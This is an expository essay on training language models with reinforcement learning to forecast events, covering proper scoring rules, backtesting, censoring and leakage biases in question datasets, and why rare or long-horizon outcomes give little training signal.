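# Training language models on forecasts that rarely resolve: what the reward teaches and what could replace it

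## Training a language model on forecasts

Reinforcement learning on forecasts trains a language model to put probabilities on future events. The model reads a question, such as whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by a given date, writes out some reasoning and ends with a probability. Once the outcome is known, a program scores that probability, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the kind of reasoning that scored well. The method comes from the training that made language models strong at mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer at once. A forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known, and a single outcome is weak evidence about whether the probability was good.

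So far, developers have trained language models mostly on questions that resolve within days or months. People often want forecasts about things that are further off or much less likely, such as the state of the climate in 2060 or a war between nuclear powers. These questions may take decades to resolve, resolve No nearly every time, or never resolve, so the training reward is missing or provides almost no information.

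### One question through the training loop

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) shows an example of the model's input. The question, with a forecast date of December 3, 2025, was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before March 1, 2026. The input included resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as the event. Authorised representatives of both governments had to sign a written agreement, and official sources or major news outlets had to confirm it. An informal understanding or a one-sided pause in the fighting would not count. The model also received ten summaries of news articles as evidence, dated from November 21 to December 2. In one, a US official said Ukraine had accepted a peace deal with only minor details left to settle. In another, Russia ruled out major concessions.

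In this example, the model answers the same question eight times. Each attempt, from reasoning to final probability, is called a rollout. Rollouts differ because a language model draws each word at random from a distribution, so one might emphasize the reported progress and end at 20% while another emphasizes Moscow's territorial demands and ends at 5%. The question settles later, at a moment called the resolution. A resolver (a person, an institution or another model) then applies the criteria and records a 1 if the event happened and a 0 if it did not. The resolver does not see the forecasts.

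A formula then turns each probability *p* and the outcome *y* into a score. Two formulas dominate:

- The Brier score is the squared difference, (*p* − *y*)². Lower is better, so trainers use its negative as the reward.
- The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened: ln *p* if the event occurred, ln(1 − *p*) if it did not. Higher is better.

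A 10% forecast that the ceasefire will be signed gets a Brier score of 0.01 if it isn't signed and 0.81 if it is. The logarithmic scores are −0.11 and −2.30. The two formulas differ most near certainty. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the logarithmic score is minus infinity when an event forecast at 0% happens. Turtel and colleagues keep the scores finite by limiting forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which makes the worst possible logarithmic score about −6.9.

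The last step is the update. Most of the work described here uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant, which compares the rollouts on one question with each other. In its simplest form the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. The difference is the rollout's advantage. A positive advantage makes every word of that rollout somewhat more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the push. (Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, a step that several forecasting teams drop because it can drive forecasts to extremes.)

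Suppose four rollouts on the ceasefire question ended at 5%, 10%, 20% and 45%. With the Brier reward the advantages are these (author's calculation, invented forecasts):

| Forecast | Advantage if no ceasefire | Advantage if ceasefire | Average if such events happen 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.061 | −0.239 | +0.031 |
| 10% | +0.054 | −0.146 | +0.034 |
| 20% | +0.024 | +0.024 | +0.024 |
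| 45% | −0.139 | +0.361 | −0.089 |

Training reinforces the 5% rollout most if nobody signs, and the 45% rollout most, by a wide margin, if someone does. If 10% was the right answer, both updates favour the wrong rollout, and only the average over many comparable questions favours the right one, narrowly.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) makes the same point with a die. The correct probability of a six is 1/6, yet no single roll gives that forecast the highest reward. Levy also tested how much this randomness hurts training, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. Each answer was replaced with a random label, so that an answer of 40 became 100 with 40% probability and 0 otherwise. In one run, a small model trained on these labels performed close to a model trained on the true answers. In a second run, with different random labels,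 its performance was closer to that of a model that had learned only how to format its answer.

### Why an honest report scores best

Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of a ceasefire is 30% and who may report any *p*. The expected Brier score is

0.3 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.7 × *p*² = (*p* − 0.3)² + 0.21.

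The squared term vanishes only at *p* = 0.3, so 30% is the best report, with an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 10% or 50% gives 0.25, and reporting 0% gives 0.30. The expected logarithmic score also peaks at 30%, at about −0.61, compared with −0.76 for a report of 10%. Some sensible-looking scores don't make 30% the best report. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, its expected value would be 0.3 + 0.4*p*, and the same forecaster would do best by reporting 0% (all author's calculations).

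The argument depends on four conditions, which later sections discuss one at a time. The event has to resolve, since a forecast without an outcome has no score. The label has to be right. If resolvers wrongly recorded one No in ten as a Yes, someone who believed the probability was 30% would expect the best score from reporting 37%. The forecaster must have no influence on the event, because anyone able to block the ceasefire could forecast 0% and then block it. Finally, the reward has to be an average over outcomes rather than a prize for rank. When only first place counts, a bold forecast that scores worse on average can be more likely to win.

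*AlphaBet* (2026) proves that properness extends to an agent that forecasts the same event repeatedly on successive dates. If the reward is a proper score and no information about the outcome leaks in, whatever maximises the training objective is also the best possible forecaster. The paper also notes that a floor under the probabilities, such as the one that keeps the logarithmic score finite, breaks exact properness, because all reports below the floor get the same score.

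Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 10% of the events given a 10% probability happen. Researchers measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort forecasts into bins, usually ten, and average the gap between the mean forecast in each bin and the share of its events that happened. Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In the test set of Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who answered 28.5% to every question would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.204 (author's calculation). Their untrained model had a calibration error of 0.110 but a better Brier score, 0.186, because it could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

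### Past events that are new to the model

Waiting three months for each ceasefire question would make training impractically slow. Trainers instead ask about events that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. The model has to forecast these events, but the trainer already knows the outcomes and can score each forecast within seconds. This is called backtesting. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic, describes the resolution as "known to us but not to the model".

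This training works only if the outcome stays hidden from the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways it can leak. The evidence in the prompt may contain information from after the forecast date, for instance because a news site has misdated an article, or the model may have learned the outcome during its original training. The second is hard to rule out when the developer has not published a training cutoff. *Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe from Thinking Machines, uses a model whose cutoff users know only from the model's own description of itself, and it advises adjusting the dates accordingly. Using only questions that have already resolved also introduces a bias, which the next section covers.

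### What training on outcomes has achieved

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter model in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, picked a random forecast date from the period each question was open, and attached news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score. They trained on the questions in chronological order and used each only once, because a second pass let the model memorise outcomes. In another run, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles. They tested on 1,265 held-out Polymarket questions, whose forecast dates all came after the last resolution in the training set, and used another model to flag headlines that revealed information from after the forecast date. Their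 best system combined seven forecasts from a model trained with ReMax, an algorithm that compares each reward with a learned baseline.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) removed people almost entirely from the pipeline. Software wrote questions from news published before a cutoff, and a separate, frozen language model read later news and recorded the outcomes, discarding any question it could not settle with high confidence. The team trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 5,120 such questions with horizons (the time from forecast to resolution) of days to several weeks, using the logarithmic score, four rollouts per question and the simple group average. The two test sets were 500 generated questions and 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting platform Metaculus.

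| Test set | Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, 1,265 questions | 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| | 14B model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| | OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| | Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| Metaculus, 293 questions | Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| | Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
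| | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Generated, 500 questions | Qwen3-32B before training | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| | Qwen3-32B after training | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.226 | 0.170 |

In both studies a small model overtook a much larger one. But on the Metaculus questions Qwen3-32B started with a Brier score of 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% to every question, so some of the improvement may come from putting probabilities in the right range rather than from better predicting which events will happen. A later comparison of scoring rules by the same company, Lightning Rod Labs, partly supports this. After training with the Brier reward, a 120-billion-parameter model's calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.057, while its ability to rank events that happened above events that did not rose only from 0.725 to 0.751, on a scale where 0.5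 is chance. However, the researchers' statistical breakdown of the errors also showed a real gain in information for this model.

Training on either proper score gave about the same accuracy in that comparison (0.165 for both), but the model trained on the logarithmic score was better calibrated, at 0.043. Mantic found the Brier reward more stable in training, possibly because it is bounded. The gains do not depend on one company's data. Mantic's own run, on about 10,000 questions, raised the same 120-billion-parameter model from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where 0 means answering 50% every time and 100 means perfect foresight. The trained model matched the best general-purpose models in Mantic's comparison.

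In a 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues simulated a one-share bet on every test question and made $52 on an outlay of $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. Where the market was highly confident, and so considered one outcome unlikely, the model's bets against it did no better than chance.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

By late 2026 the best AI systems are at or near the level of top human forecasters on short questions that resolve cleanly. In a Metaculus tournament described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is no evidence of a difference (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. The best individual forecasters are still human, with professionals taking the top four places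 and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier.

Other comparisons broadly agree. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. However, the comparison extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that some of the supposedly harder questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered by checking a database, and that its clients bring it problems with far less data. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting firm and had doubted such systems a year before, counted five AI agents in the top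 ten of the summer's Metaculus Cup.

These results are only weak evidence about outcome training. Mantic wrote in March that the most successful tournament systems were ordinary language models combined with software that searched for evidence, and that, to its knowledge, nobody had trained those models to forecast. The forecasting horizons are also short. All 297 questions that Metaculus scored in the spring season of the same series resolved between January and May 2026.

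### Late, rare and never-resolving outcomes

Whether Ukraine will belong to NATO in 2045 is a clear question, but its answer will come too late to train a model now. Backtesting helps only a little, since its longest possible horizon is the time since the model's knowledge cutoff, at present a few years at most. The scoring-rule comparison used horizons of 7 to 90 days, and skill at that range may not carry over to much longer horizons. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) gives the example of a forecaster who has learned that things change more slowly than people expect, which is a good habit over months but perhaps a bad one over decades.

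The question of whether any state will use a nuclear weapon in war next year, by contrast, resolves on schedule, and the answer has been No every year since 1945. Because the labels for rare events are nearly all the same, a careful forecaster and a careless one get almost identical scores until the event happens. Some questions both resolve late and concern rare events. One is whether humans will go extinct by 2100, and if they did, nobody would be left to record a Yes.

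Other questions have no outcome to wait for. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of whether electing one party harms the economy. A forecast of how likely a bad economy is if that party wins can be scored only if the party wins. Even then, it does not answer the causal question, because a bad economy may be why the party won. Answering the causal question would require seeing the same country with the other party in power. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to study such forecasts in the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what happens.

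## Which questions reach the training set

A forecast about Ukraine's NATO membership in 2045 cannot be scored today. Giving every rollout the same placeholder reward would not help, because every advantage would then be zero. The model's forecasts for 2045 therefore depend on what it learned from questions that have resolved. Those questions are not a random sample of what people ask, and a model can learn from the ways they differ from the rest.

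### Early outcomes are one-sided

Suppose a trainer collects 1,000 questions of the form "will X happen within ten years?" Each event has a true probability of 20%, with a constant chance of about 2.2% of happening in any year if it hasn't happened already. After one year, about 22 questions have resolved Yes and none have resolved No, because a question can't resolve No until the ten years are over. After nine years, about 182 have resolved Yes and still none have resolved No. The remaining questions resolve at the deadline, about 800 of them No (author's calculations).

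If the trainer drops the 978 questions that are still open after a year, every remaining label is Yes and the best-scoring forecast is 100%. If the trainer counts them as No, the best-scoring forecast is 2.2%, which is correct for a one-year horizon but far too low for a ten-year one. Online advertisers have the second problem. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) describes training data in which a click counts as a failed sale when the customer hasn't bought anything yet.

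Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, studied the first problem by simulating 100,000 events and a perfect forecaster who knew the true probability of each. Whenever data collection stopped before all deadlines had passed, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had predicted. Training on such data would push even perfect forecasts upwards. The effect was smaller in real data from Metaculus, where only 35 of 2,018 resolved questions had a deadline after the day of collection. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 questions about when something would happen in AI. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than predicted, which is weak evidence about the other 34.

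The direction of the bias depends on the question's wording. For example, "Will the treaty stay in force until 2036?" can resolve early only as No. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, classified 2,005 Metaculus questions by hand and found 798 that could resolve early only as Yes and 197 that could do so only as No. When early resolutions dominate the data, a model learns from both kinds to expect change.

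Hoga and Lehmann were mainly interested in impatient people, who care more about a reward that comes soon. If an early Yes counts 1 + *r* times as much as any other outcome, the best report under the Brier score is no longer the true probability *q* but

(*q* + *er*) / (1 + *er*),

where *e* is the probability of an early Yes. The formula does not care where the extra weight comes from. A dataset that captures early Yeses ten times as reliably as other outcomes has *r* = 9, so with *q* = 20% and *e* = 2.2% the best report is 33% (author's calculation). Human forecasters do show a bias in this direction. For events that happened 30% of the time, Hoga and Lehmann estimate that the average forecaster gave 32.9% if the date was fixed and 36.4% if the event could come early. They can't fully exclude a cognitive bias as the cause, although the bias reversed in a small set of questions that asked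 whether something would *not* happen. For trained language models, the inflation is derived from the reward.

### Reweighting the questions that resolved

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Statisticians call these cases censored. *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* explains that patients who live longer are more likely to outlast the study, so dropping the survivors over-represents early deaths. The standard correction gives censored cases zero weight and increases the weight of the others to compensate.

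Let *G*(*t*) be the share of questions that opened at least *t* years ago. The trainer divides the squared error on a question that resolved Yes after *t* years by *G*(*t*), and the squared error on a question that resolved No by *G*(10). This fails in the example above, where no question is ten years old and *G*(10) is therefore zero. Suppose instead that 900 of the questions opened a year ago and 100 opened ten years ago. Across both groups, about 22 questions resolved Yes in their first year, and these get a weight of 1. The 18 later Yeses and the 80 Nos come only from the old group, which is a tenth of the questions, so they get a weight of 10. The weighted totals are about 200 Yeses and 800 Nos.

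| Treatment of open questions | Best forecast if all opened a year ago | Best forecast if 100 opened ten years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 100% | 33% |
| Count them as No | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| Drop them and reweight the rest | Undefined | 20% |

(Author's calculations; the true probability is 20% throughout.)

*The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) shows that the weighted score has the same expected value as the ordinary Brier score on complete data, if *G* is known and above zero at the deadline. The weighting also assumes that a question's age is unrelated to its outcome. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) reports that if censoring depends on the features of a case, the weighted scores are generally improper, so a wrong forecast can score better than the true one. Forecasting questions probably violate this assumption. For example, ten-year questions about AI are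 mostly recent, while those about oil prices or border disputes may be old. A trainer could estimate *G* separately for each topic, but would then need old questions on every topic. Large weights also increase the effect of luck, since one surprising outcome in the old group counts ten times as much in training.

Language models raise a problem that patient studies don't have, because a model whose knowledge cutoff was a year ago may have been trained on data covering the first nine years of a ten-year question. No ten-year question is then both complete and absent from the training data, so *G*(10) is zero again. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) finds that the Brier score works normally for horizons shorter than the observation time and is "vacuous beyond it". Reweighting can therefore correct the balance among questions that run for a few months, but it can't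 provide evidence about ten-year questions.

Lehmann prefers to ask for a separate probability for each period. In the example, the question about the first year resolves on schedule, with 22 Yeses and 978 Nos, so a forecast of 2.2% earns the most reward. Turning that into a forecast of 20% over ten years requires assuming that the yearly risk stays constant, which the first year's data can't confirm.

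Another approach trains the model to rank cases instead of estimating probabilities. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) gives the example of one patient who has the event after five years, a second who has it after ten, and a third whom researchers lose track of after eight. The third patient went longer without the event than the first, so that comparison can be used for training. The third can't be compared with the second, because no one knows which of them went longer. A forecaster trained this way might learn that one war is more likely to start soon than another without learning how likely either is.

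### When resolution gives away the answer

The same selection can leak answers in a backtest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) calls this logical leakage and gives the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The traveller can grade the forecast only if the answer is Yes. Leakage can also point to No. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. But a forecaster who knows that the question had resolved by 2025 can rule out Yes, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

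Paleka and colleagues found such questions in published datasets. Halawi and colleagues had collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, without removing those with much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset could be answered just from the fact that they had resolved. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%. The problem had come up earlier in the forum of *The Autocast Competition* (Autocast, 2022), a contest for AI forecasters, where a participant suggested that leaning towards Yes long before a question's listed deadline could earn a very high score. The organisers agreed that this gave some signal on true-or-false questions and wrote that good models should take it into account, but they doubted it was enough on its own.

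Exploiting this on a test requires recognizing or guessing that the test is a backtest, but training can teach the same bias without any such recognition. If distant deadlines go with Yes labels, the reward favours higher forecasts whenever the deadline is distant, and the model may keep raising its forecasts for distant deadlines when users ask about events that are still open. The overall share of leaky questions can understate the harm, because 3.8% of a dataset might include nearly all of its long-horizon questions. The effect of training on these questions is inferred from the reward, since the audit counted flawed questions and did not measure what a forecaster trained on them would learn.

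Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which the evaluator could have verified every possible answer by the time of the evaluation. Turtel and colleagues followed a similar rule in *Future-as-Label*, using only events guaranteed to resolve by a set time. The rule removes the leak, but it also removes every question whose deadline is still ahead, including all the ten-year questions in the example. A training set without the leak is therefore limited to short-horizon questions, like those in the 7-to-90-day set in the scoring-rule comparison.

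### Questions written from the news

Generating questions from news articles gives trainers thousands of recent examples, but newspapers mostly report things that happened. An article may cover school closures in Nevada, while no one writes about the schools in Washington that stayed open. The questions can also be oddly specific. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are ones nobody would have asked beforehand, though they admit the judgement is subjective.

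To test whether the answers could be predicted from the wording alone, the researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the dataset's earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news articles. The paper's main text reports an accuracy above 80% on yes-or-no questions, which were balanced so that always answering Yes would score 50%. The appendix instead reports up to 80% on questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%. Either way, a model with no information about the events could usually pick the answer from the text of the question. DeBERTa did much worse on questions written by people, scoring 55% on Metaculus and 59% on Manifold. When the researchers reran the question generator with a newer model and better prompts, DeBERTa still scored 55% on the four-option version.

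Normally, each extra detail makes an event less likely. But in questions written from the news, detail is a sign that the question writer already knew what happened, so a model could learn to raise its forecast as the description gets more specific. It would then overestimate the probability of disaster scenarios, which people often describe in detail. No one has shown that trained forecasters do this, but the classifier results show that the wording contains some cue.

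Dai and colleagues, and Paleka's group in an earlier paper, tried to correct the imbalance by adding copies of questions, altered so that they resolve the other way. But the copies are just as oddly specific as the originals, and they can't restore subjects that have dropped out of the news. For example, someone in 2024 could have asked what a company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed early in 2025, the answer would be zero, but few later articles would prompt that question.

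*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that such leaks can damage a trained forecaster. The researchers used a language model to write questions with short free-text answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Over 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer, even though they had prompted the model to avoid this. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on different versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made its forecasts worse. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaked answers removed improved them, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved them more.

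### Training in date order

Questions that are clean individually can still leak information to one another. If a model trains on who won an election and is then asked who will win the primary, it has already learned the answer. Sorting the questions by resolution date prevents this but shortens the forecasting horizon. A model reaches a question asked on 1 March and resolved on 1 June only after training on outcomes from as late as 31 May. The prompt is still dated 1 March, but the weights may contain three months of later news, so the model is practising a forecast one day ahead. Paleka and colleagues conclude that training in date order teaches a model to predict only over short horizons.

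Under a stricter method, a model training on a question would previously have learned only from outcomes known before that question's forecast date. In the twelve months after the model's cutoff, this allows four successive rounds of training with three-month questions and none with ten-year questions (author's calculation).

Chandak and colleagues saw no notable difference between training in order of resolution date and training in random order. This suggests that leakage between questions did little harm in their data, but both orders let later information into the weights, and the team compared them on 207 questions from a single month. The comparison can't show whether either order teaches a model to forecast years ahead.

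The short window also ties training to one period of history. Most of the 345 resolved questions in the *WorldReasoner* benchmark (2026) resolved between December 2025 and February 2026. Lee, Yang and colleagues point out in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) that a model trained on economic indicators from a boom may do badly in a downturn. According to Paleka and colleagues, the period available for backtesting has also been shrinking, because developers release models sooner after their knowledge cutoffs and replace them faster.

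### Filters for clear answers

Trainers also remove questions deliberately, mostly to avoid wrong labels. Chandak and colleagues published the number of questions left after each step, which shows how many a careful pipeline discards. The last column gives the author's inference about which questions each step favours.

| Step | Questions left | What the step favours |
|---|---|---|
| Write questions from 248,321 articles | 744,963 | Events that a newspaper covered |
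| Check that the article settles the answer | 295,274 | Outcomes that one article states outright |
| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 | Clear, unique answers |
| Remove leaked answers | 150,500 | Questions that need a forecast |
| Remove numerical answers | 62,279 | Names and places over death tolls and prices |
| Keep questions resolving from 2024 on | 52,183 | Recent conditions |

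Other filters select questions by topic and popularity. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared the errors of several language models, excluded Metaculus questions with ambiguous resolutions or fewer than 20 forecasters. Paleka and colleagues found that requiring a minimum number of forecasters removes many reasonable questions, especially those that resolve quickly. This requirement therefore favours questions that take longer to resolve, but only on subjects that already interest forecasters.

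Turtel and colleagues discarded questions that the resolver couldn't settle confidently. This could remove more Nos than Yeses, because the signing of a treaty is announced, for example, while a failure to sign may go unreported. If so, the effect is not overwhelming, since most of the events in the same company's later test set did not happen.

The share of Yes answers also varies by source. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that only 12% of 200 prediction-market questions from ForecastBench resolved Yes, compared with 41% to 44% of the benchmark's questions about statistical series. A model can reduce its error by recognising a source's style and starting from its usual rate of Yes answers. This is sensible for other questions from that source, but the rate is irrelevant to a user's question about nuclear war that is phrased like a Polymarket contract.

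Excluding ambiguous questions removes cases where events nearly met the resolution criteria, such as a ceasefire that both sides observed but never signed. Suppose 100 similar disputes end in 30 signed agreements, 50 clear failures and 20 arguable cases. Without the arguable cases, a forecast of 37.5% scores best. The right forecast would have been 30% if a strict resolver counted all the arguable cases as No, or 50% if a lenient one counted them all as Yes (author's calculation, invented numbers). The model also never trains on outcomes that the question writers failed to anticipate, which are more likely for questions that run for decades.

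## What rare events contribute to the score

Even if a trainer solved all of these selection problems and had a large set of rare-event questions with correct labels, the model might still learn little from them. A serious error about a rare event barely changes the average score, and most sets of such questions contain too few events to show which forecaster was right.

### What a wrong probability costs

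Let *p* now be the true probability of an event and *q* the forecast. The expected Brier score from the ceasefire example then takes the general form

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The term *p*(1 − *p*) stays the same whatever the forecaster reports, so reporting *q* instead of *p* costs (*p* − *q*)². The expected logarithmic score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). It falls short of its best value, at *q* = *p*, by

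*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Brier cost depends only on the distance between the two probabilities. The logarithmic cost also depends on their ratio, so it can be large when both are small.

| True probability | Forecast | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
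| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0000000081 | 0.00014 |

(Author's calculations.)

An insurer who believed a risk was 0.1% when it was really 1% would charge a tenth of the right premium. Under the Brier score, this error adds less than a hundredth as much to the expected penalty as forecasting 60% for a fair coin flip. Under the logarithmic score, it adds about 70% as much. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, ask what a prudent US president would have done differently if intelligence briefings in late 2019 had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. If 10% was right, staying at 1% would have added less to the expected Brier penalty than the coin-flip error does, but seven times as much to the expected logarithmic penalty.

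These penalties also affect how strongly each question changes the model. Suppose two rollouts on a 1% question give forecasts of 0.1% and 1%, and the event doesn't happen. Their Brier rewards differ by 0.0001. On a coin-flip question, the rewards for forecasts of 50% and 60% would differ by about 0.1, so in the simplest form of GRPO the coin-flip question produces an update about a thousand times larger. With the logarithmic reward, the gap on the rare question is 0.009 if the event doesn't happen and 2.3 if it does (author's calculations), so most of what the model learns about rare events comes from a few very large updates.

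The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how they weight the decisions a forecast could affect. Suppose one household buys flood insurance if the risk is above 0.5%, and another moves away only if it is above 20%. Forecasting 0.1% when the true risk is 1% misleads the first household and makes no difference to the second. Any smooth proper score for yes-or-no questions adds up such mistakes over every threshold *t* between the true probability and the forecast, multiplying the distance from *t* to the true probability by a weight *w*(*t*). The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and less than 1% of the scale lies between 0.1% and 1%. The logarithmic score uses the weight 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%.

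### Most samples contain too few events

A hundred independent questions about 1% events contain no event at all 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Whenever that happens, a forecaster who answered 0.1% every time beats one who correctly answered 1%, under either score. More questions help, but slowly:

| Number of 1% questions | Chance that the 0.1% forecaster has the better Brier score | Chance that it has the better logarithmic score |
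|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 500 | 12% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 1% |

(Author's calculations.)

The logarithmic score identifies the better forecaster after fewer events than the Brier score does. The 1% forecaster comes out ahead once more than 0.39% of the events have happened under the logarithmic score, compared with 0.55% under the Brier score. With 100 questions this advantage disappears, because under both scores the 1% forecaster comes out ahead if at least one event happens and behind if none do.

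For a 95% chance of seeing even one event, a trainer needs about 300 questions if each event has a 1% probability, 3,000 at 0.1% and 30,000 at 0.01%. Measuring a rate takes many more questions, because the relative error of an observed frequency is roughly one over the square root of the number of events. Estimating a 1% rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 100 events, or 10,000 questions (author's calculations). Turtel and colleagues had 8,041 questions of all kinds in their scoring-rule comparison.

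All of this assumes that the questions are independent. A hundred questions about whether particular countries will default next year may depend on the same financial crisis, in which case they provide little more information than a handful would. The labels also have to be extremely reliable. If one question in a hundred truly resolves Yes, a resolver that wrongly records one No in a hundred as a Yes produces about as many false events as real ones.

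Differences in skill are hard to detect even on ordinary questions. The professionals' lead over the best bots on Metaculus was 1.25 points per question in spring 2026 and had shrunk by summer, but Wilson reports that chance could easily explain the decrease (p = 0.784).

The US intelligence tournaments that made superforecasters well known avoided the problem by leaving out rare events. According to Tetlock and colleagues, the organisers chose questions about events that experts considered 10% to 90% likely. On more than 400 such questions, average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the control group and other competitors. Tetlock and colleagues see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of selecting and training forecasters to fall towards zero as events get rarer, although nobody had tested at what point the benefits disappear. A language model that matches superforecasters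 on ordinary questions is therefore matching people whose skill on rare events is mostly unknown.

### Good forecasts with bad scores

Paleka and colleagues give an example of how an average score can hide skill at predicting rare events. A dataset has 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster answers every rare-event question perfectly but answers 50% on the coin flips, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another answers 5% on every rare-event question but scores 0.15 on the coin flips instead of 0.25, for an average of about 0.1. The second forecaster gets the better average despite knowing only the base rate of the rare events.

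The second forecaster in this example needs considerable skill to reach 0.15, because it has to sort the coin flips into events that happen about 18% of the time and events that happen about 82% of the time. But sorting them into 28% and 72% groups would improve the score as much as perfect foresight about the 5% events. If the rare events had a 1% base rate, 40% and 60% groups would be enough. Under the logarithmic score, the gap in the original example is narrower, but the second forecaster still does better, with −0.338 against −0.347 for the forecaster who foresees the rare events (author's calculations).

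Calibration has a different problem, which is that a more useful forecast can be worse calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and a separate question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster is worse calibrated, because one of the five front-runners wins, so the events given 10% happen 20% of the time and the events given 0.5% never happen.

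Proper scores rank these two forecasters correctly. The better-informed one has a Brier score of 0.0085 compared with 0.0099, and a logarithmic score of −0.032 compared with −0.056. Its poor calibration also comes partly from looking at only one conclave, in which the five front-runners produce either one pope or none. If front-runners win half of all conclaves, the 10% forecasts come true 10% of the time over many conclaves (author's calculations). But conclaves are so rare that a trainer may only ever see one.

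### Five scoring rules on one model

All proper scores have the same best answer, so the choice between them would not matter for a forecaster with unlimited data and perfect training. In their scoring-rule comparison, Turtel and colleagues tested how much the choice matters in practice. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions, separately with each of five rewards, keeping the settings and number of training steps fixed. They then drew five forecasts for each of 965 new questions.

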